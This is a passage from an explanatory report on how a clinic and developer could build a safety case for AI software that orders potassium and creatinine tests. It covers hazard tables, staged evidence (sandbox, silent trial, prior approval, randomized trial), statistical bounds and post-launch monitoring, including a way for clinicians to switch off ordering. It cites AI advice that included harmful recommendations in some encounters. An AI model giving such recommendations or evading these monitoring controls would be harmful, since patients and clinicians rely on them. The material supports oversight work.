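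Mrs. Dunn's potassium test doesn't need any of this, because her physician can already order it in the note of March 2 and let software send the request. A license would matter only if the software chose tests that no clinician had foreseen, which is also the use with the least evidence from real patients.

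## What assurance should come before clinical use?

Before software orders tests without a clinician's approval, its developer and the clinic should write down why they think that use is safe and support each step with evidence. This is feasible for a narrow use such as routine potassium and kidney tests. The evidence has to come in stages, because the studies so far are too small to rule out rare but serious harm. If none of 98 patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 percent.

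### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start writing the safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this approach with compliance, which treats a technology as safe if it meets specific technical standards. Software could meet every rule for FHIR messages and still skip Mrs. Dunn's test.

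Writing the argument down also exposes assumptions, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* points out. Mrs. Dunn's test is due on March 30, four weeks after her dose increase. But the Polish Society of Nephrology, in *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, suggests testing within 7 to 14 days, or by March 16. A clinic that lets its software wait four weeks would have to justify the longer interval.

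Makers of medical devices already follow a related process under the international standard ISO 14971. They identify each hazard, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and control it. The standard doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, according to *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*, so the developer has to choose a limit and defend it. Risk analysts commonly split the estimate into two parts:

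P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm | hazardous situation)

The hazardous situation here is a dangerously high potassium level that nobody tests for. Suppose the software misses 1 in 100 due tests, 2 percent of patients have such a level after a dose change, and 5 percent of patients with an untested high level suffer serious harm. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000 dose changes. This assumes the software is equally likely to miss a test for any patient. In practice, patients who use several clinics and take many drugs are likely to have more gaps in their records and more potassium problems. If 20 percent of the patients whose tests the software misses have high potassium, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000.

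In England, where the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply, a hospital or practice can demand the manufacturer's safety case report, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. But the current versions of the standards date from 2018. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), a hospital pharmacist who works on electronic prescribing, criticises them for assuming that software behaves consistently and that testing reveals every risk. Focus groups in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* also found gaps on AI and on monitoring after launch, though all wanted the standards to remain mandatory. A public consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

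The best-known method for assuring machine learning is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It provides reusable patterns of argument and a six-stage process for gathering the evidence, from defining the system's scope and safety requirements, through data, training and testing, to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and lists 34 pieces of evidence.

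A company that builds its assistant on another firm's language model can't supply much of the AMLAS evidence about data and training, because it took no part in either. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, AMLAS-style arguments also don't fully cover how clinicians use the AI's output. The company therefore has to rely more on testing the whole service and limiting what the model can do. Limits also matter because, according to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), researchers are least able to show that an AI system will behave as its role requires when nothing constrains it.

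Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They defined four hazards that a computer could count, such as giving the maximum dose of a blood-pressure-raising drug to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. In hospital records, clinicians' decisions fit one of the definitions at 21,489 of 984,269 points, compared with 20,079 for the AI Clinician's suggestions. Retraining the AI Clinician with a penalty for such decisions reduced its count to 18,929.

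The software's number is only 12 percent below the clinicians', and some of the decisions may have been right for reasons the records don't show. The procedure is still a good model for test ordering, because it measures clinicians and software against the same definition of a hazard.

### A safety case for potassium and creatinine tests

For Mrs. Dunn's clinic, the claim might read: "In adults who take an ACE inhibitor, an angiotensin receptor blocker or spironolactone, software that orders potassium and creatinine tests under our written protocol seriously harms fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 a year. Patients get the tests they are due at least as often as they do now." Angiotensin receptor blockers and spironolactone, like ACE inhibitors, can raise potassium. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is an example, and the clinic would have to justify its own.

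The claim covers one software version, one clinic and two tests. It leaves out pregnant women and patients on dialysis. Patients whose potassium was above 5.0 mmol/L also go straight to a physician, because guidelines cited in *Optimization of Renin-Angiotensin-Aldosterone Inhibitor Therapies for Evidence-Based Indications* advise against starting such drugs above that level. Mrs. Dunn's potassium of 4.9 is just within the limit.

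*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists hazards at each step of a clinical agent's work, from reading an incomplete record to entering an unsafe order. The table lists the hazards at each step of keeping patients' records and ordering tests.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact in the memory prevents the order | The EHR's prescription record starts a timer, and only a matching laboratory result stops it | Tests with planted errors; missed tests in a silent trial | The EHR may lack drugs from other clinics |
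| The test comes too late because the system doesn't know about ibuprofen | The system asks about painkillers after each dose change, whatever its memory contains | Simulated patients who stop and restart drugs; comparison with a pharmacist's interview | Patients may not know that a product contains ibuprofen |
| The software uses another person's result | Ordinary software checks the identifiers | Planted results from relatives | A relative may use the patient's login |
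| The software repeats tests needlessly | It searches for open orders and has a monthly limit, which a clinician can override | Duplicate rate in a silent trial | Outside laboratories' results may arrive late |
| Nobody acts on a high result | No order goes out without a named clinician and a delegate | Drills at night and on weekends | A clinician may read the result and change nothing |
| The physician accepts a wrong explanation of the result | The screen separates the result from the explanation, and an unusually large rise prompts questions about other drugs | Trials with physicians and planted wrong explanations | A plausible explanation may still persuade |
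| The software stops working unnoticed | A separate program compares expected and actual orders every day | Deliberate shutdowns | Small faults may not show in the totals |

Most of these controls work outside the language model, so the clinic can test them like any other software. The control for painkillers is the main exception because it depends on a conversation. The hazard it addresses is common. *Laboratory Monitoring of Patients Treated with Antihypertensive Drugs* followed 2,696 people who took drugs such as Mrs. Dunn's and then started an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Only 10.7 percent had both creatinine and potassium tests within three weeks. Unlike Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen, those painkillers appeared in pharmacy records.

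The software also has little control over whether a clinician acts on the result. Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues (2017), in *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy*, studied British patients who were already taking an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug and then started spironolactone or a closely related drug. Of the 128 whose first test showed potassium of 6 mmol/L or more, a level at which guidelines recommend stopping the new drug, only 68 stopped it within about a month. An ordering system could therefore work perfectly and still leave many such patients at risk.

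### Six stages of evidence

Ahn (2026) argues in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that the more an agent can do, the more evidence it needs. A system that orders tests could progress through six stages, with its software kept unchanged during each one.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in a sandbox | Whether the controls withstand contradictions and out-of-date facts | Any planted fact that cancels a due test |
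| Simulated patients followed for months | How quickly false facts build up and how long they last | A share of false records still rising after a simulated year |
| Silent trial | Missing data, local differences, missed and needless orders | More missed tests than in current care, overall or in any patient group |
| Prior approval of every order | How clinicians and patients respond | Reviewers who often pass planted errors, or approvals that arrive after the due date |
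| Later review within limits | Less common faults and the real workload | Any serious harm linked to the system, until the clinic finds and fixes the cause |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better | More deaths or hospital admissions, overall or at one site |

In the sandbox stage, the developer would plant the husband's potassium result, an old lisinopril dose or a false "stopped ibuprofen" in test records and check which orders go out. Existing memory benchmarks can't replace this stage because they don't test whether a wrong memory leads to a missed order. Each case should run several times with different wording, because *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of advice on how urgently patients need care, found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. A single failure of a control is enough to keep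 the system at this stage, because the same fault could affect every patient whose record contains that error.

For the simulation over months, each patient needs a hidden list of true facts, such as which drugs the patient is taking that week. The simulator calculates potassium from that list and reveals it only if the agent orders the test. An agent that forgets the ibuprofen must then deal with the consequences, unlike AMIE, whose results came from a script. At each visit, ordinary software compares the agent's memory with the hidden list to measure directly how often false facts arise and how often the system corrects them. But simulated patients may give tidier accounts than real ones, so some should forget things, contradict themselves or ask on behalf of a spouse.

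In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data but the hospital doesn't carry out its decisions. In *The silent trial*, a program that predicted blocked kidneys in infants had scored 0.90 in development, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients it scored 0.50. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the program scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. If the hospital had put the original program straight into use, it could have misled clinicians for months.

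*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that no formal guidelines exist for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the head of a project to write guidelines wants the trials to become mandatory. Hospitals can already use the results in a safety case. An NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran its software without showing radiologists its output and used the findings to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires.

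Test ordering makes it harder to run a silent trial, in which the assistant's orders are logged but not placed. The assistant still has to talk to patients, because otherwise it would miss information such as their ibuprofen use. The trial also can't show what an additional test would have found. If the log shows that a patient's potassium test is overdue, the clinic can't reasonably ignore it to avoid affecting the study. A clinician outside the study should receive urgent cases, even though this makes the trial less silent.

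Requiring a clinician's prior approval adds some protection but shouldn't count as proof of safety. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of AI advice in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The advice matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but 7.8 percent of encounters included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians followed it fully or partly in 59 percent of those encounters, or about 4.6 percent of the total. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A clinic can measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong orders by adding a few known ones to the queue, as long as the software blocks them from reaching the laboratory.

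Later review should begin with only the named drugs and a limited number of patients, as in Utah's prescription pilots. The samples reviewed should include patients for whom the software ordered nothing.

### Why the last stage needs a randomized trial

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert that appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient with a sudden loss of kidney function. Two ethics boards judged the study to be of minimal risk and waived patients' consent. The record software randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six US hospitals to the alert or to usual care. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the alert group and 20.9 percent of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died.

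In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent under usual care. This may be partly chance, because those hospitals had only 765 patients and the team chose to group hospitals by teaching status after seeing the data. The alerts prompted more fluids and tests, but these did not appear to explain the deaths. An outside safety board reviewed the trial four times while it ran but did not look at each hospital separately.

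Weaker studies had suggested that alerts like these help. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 nonrandomized studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomized trials found less benefit and possible harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury progressed less often. Software for potassium tests could likewise increase testing without improving patients' health.

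### How many patients are enough?

Suppose each patient independently has a probability *p* of serious harm. The chance that none of *n* patients comes to harm is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications, when *n* is above 30.

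| Patients, none harmed | Highest plausible risk |
|---|---|
| 98, as in AMIE's Boston study | 3% |
| 250, as in the first phase in Utah | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The rule works only if someone has checked every patient for harm, over a long enough period for it to appear. If one patient is harmed, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the clinic would need about 47,000 patients, not 30,000, to support its claim of 1 in 10,000.

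Repeated visits by one patient don't count as separate cases. If the memory lacks Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen in March, it will probably still lack it in April, so her two visits provide less information than visits by two different people. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of cases:

effective *n* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the total number of visits, *m* is the number per patient, and ρ measures how similar one patient's visits are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The table applies this to 250 patients with 12 visits each and no harm.

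| ρ | Effective cases | Upper bound per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,429 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 462 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 250 | 1.2% |

If nobody has come to harm, the data can't show which value of ρ is right. The cautious choice is to count patients rather than visits, which gives 1.2 percent. A company that advertises 3,000 safe visits could be overstating its evidence twelvefold.

Counting only patients treats someone followed for a month the same as someone followed for two years, so a study should also report patient-months, the sum of the months for which it followed each patient. With no harms in *T* patient-months, the upper bound on the monthly rate is about 3/*T*. Following 250 people for a year or 3,000 people for a month gives 3,000 patient-months, and so a bound of 0.1 percent a month.

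The two studies would not be equally informative about memory, though. The formula assumes the same risk every month, but false facts may accumulate. In the earlier calculation with no correction, 2 percent of records were false after one visit and 21.5 percent after twelve. A study that followed 3,000 people for a month each would miss nearly all of this growth, so the clinic also needs to report how many patients it followed for at least a year.

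Even 30,000 patients aren't fully independent if they all use the same software, because one faulty update could affect all of them at once. The 3/*n* rule doesn't account for that kind of failure.

The number of patients needed for a trial of benefit depends on the outcome it measures. In Sinnott and colleagues' study, about 50 percent of patients had a blood test within a month. A randomized trial would need about 170 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase to 65 percent (80 percent power). With the same power, it would need about 10,800 in each group to detect a fall in serious potassium or kidney problems from 2 to 1.5 percent. A trial that large is affordable only if the record system enrolls patients and collects outcomes automatically, as it did for Wilson and colleagues.

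### After approval

The clinic still has to check the system once it is in routine use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, change and retire medical AI in practice. A simple check is to look for days with no orders. If the software averages five orders a day, a day with none would happen by chance only 0.7 percent of the time (*e*⁻⁵), so it should prompt someone to investigate.

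Incident reports won't reveal every missed test, so the clinic should also search every month for patients who went to hospital with high potassium or kidney failure. For each patient, it should check whether a test was due and what the system's memory contained at the time. Staff should report near misses too, such as a misfiled result that someone caught before it led to a test being canceled.

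Results need separate checks for different groups of patients, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure. If none of 3,000 patients comes to harm but only 60 of them used the assistant in Spanish, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 5 percent for that group, compared with 0.1 percent for all patients. Older patients who take many drugs, people who attend several clinics and people who rely on relatives to type for them should also be counted separately. The assistant's actions may need prior approval for longer in small groups.

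Any change to the model, its instructions, the memory design or the ordering tool can invalidate earlier evidence. The clinic's contract should forbid unannounced changes. Before an update, the developer should repeat the planted-error tests and run both versions side by side, with only the old one placing orders. The developer should also test the new version in a sandbox on copies of real memories, because it has to work with memories the old version wrote. For example, if the old version stored "stopped ibuprofen (few days)" and the new one reads only "stopped ibuprofen", the update has created a false fact without any new conversation.

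How much retesting a change needs depends on what it affects. New wording in a reminder message may need only a few checks, while a system with a new language model should go back at least to a silent trial. The 3/*n* count should then restart, unless the developer can show that the old evidence still applies.

Finally, the clinic needs a way to switch off ordering without losing the record. The simplest method is to withdraw the software's permission to create orders on the EHR server, which works even if the agent is faulty. Clinicians keep read access to the memory, and the order timers keep running. Staff receive a list of open orders and tests due in the next month, and results still go to the named clinicians. Any clinician on duty should be able to switch off ordering without asking the company, and the clinic should practice this before launch.

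### The cost of delay

Some patients will go without tests while the developer completes these stages. Existing care sets a poor standard. Sinnott and colleagues found that only 31.2 percent of patients had a blood test within two weeks of starting the new drug. Patients who began with a potassium of 5.0 to 5.5 had about 3.6 times the odds of reaching a dangerous level as those who began below 5.0, but were no more likely to get a prompt test. *Serum creatinine elevation after renin-angiotensin system blockade and long term cardiorenal risks* cites data showing that only 10 percent of patients who started an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug received the recommended monitoring.

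A clinic that waits to use AI can't assume that its current arrangement is free of harm. Two months after starting the drug, 3,738 of the 10,258 patients Sinnott and colleagues were still following had not had a blood test. If 2 percent of them had a potassium level of 6 or more, the same share as among those tested, then roughly 75 people had a dangerous level that nobody knew about. The true number may be lower, because physicians may have been more likely to test patients who seemed at risk. Some of the untested patients would have missed their appointments even if software had ordered the tests.

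The argument for speed is weaker for people who have no physician, although companies often cite them first. Software could order their tests, but someone would still have to treat high potassium if a test found it. These patients need a clinician who takes responsibility for their results, and dropping the silent trial wouldn't give them one.

Staged approval shortens the wait while still requiring the evidence. The sandbox and simulation stages involve no patients and might take weeks. Patients start to benefit at the prior-approval stage, when the software finds overdue tests and a clinician signs the orders. A requirement for 30,000 harm-free patients before any real use could not be met, because that evidence can only come from real use.

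The clinic can use the 3/*n* rule to decide how fast to expand. If none of 250 patients has been harmed, the risk could still be as high as 1.2 percent, so up to about 12 of the next 1,000 patients could be harmed. Expanding straight to 100,000 patients could harm up to about 1,200. For potassium tests, the clinic can weigh the 12 possible harms against the harm that missed tests already cause, and may reasonably go ahead with the next 1,000 patients. For scans or biopsies, where a needless order can itself injure someone, it should keep prior approval for longer.
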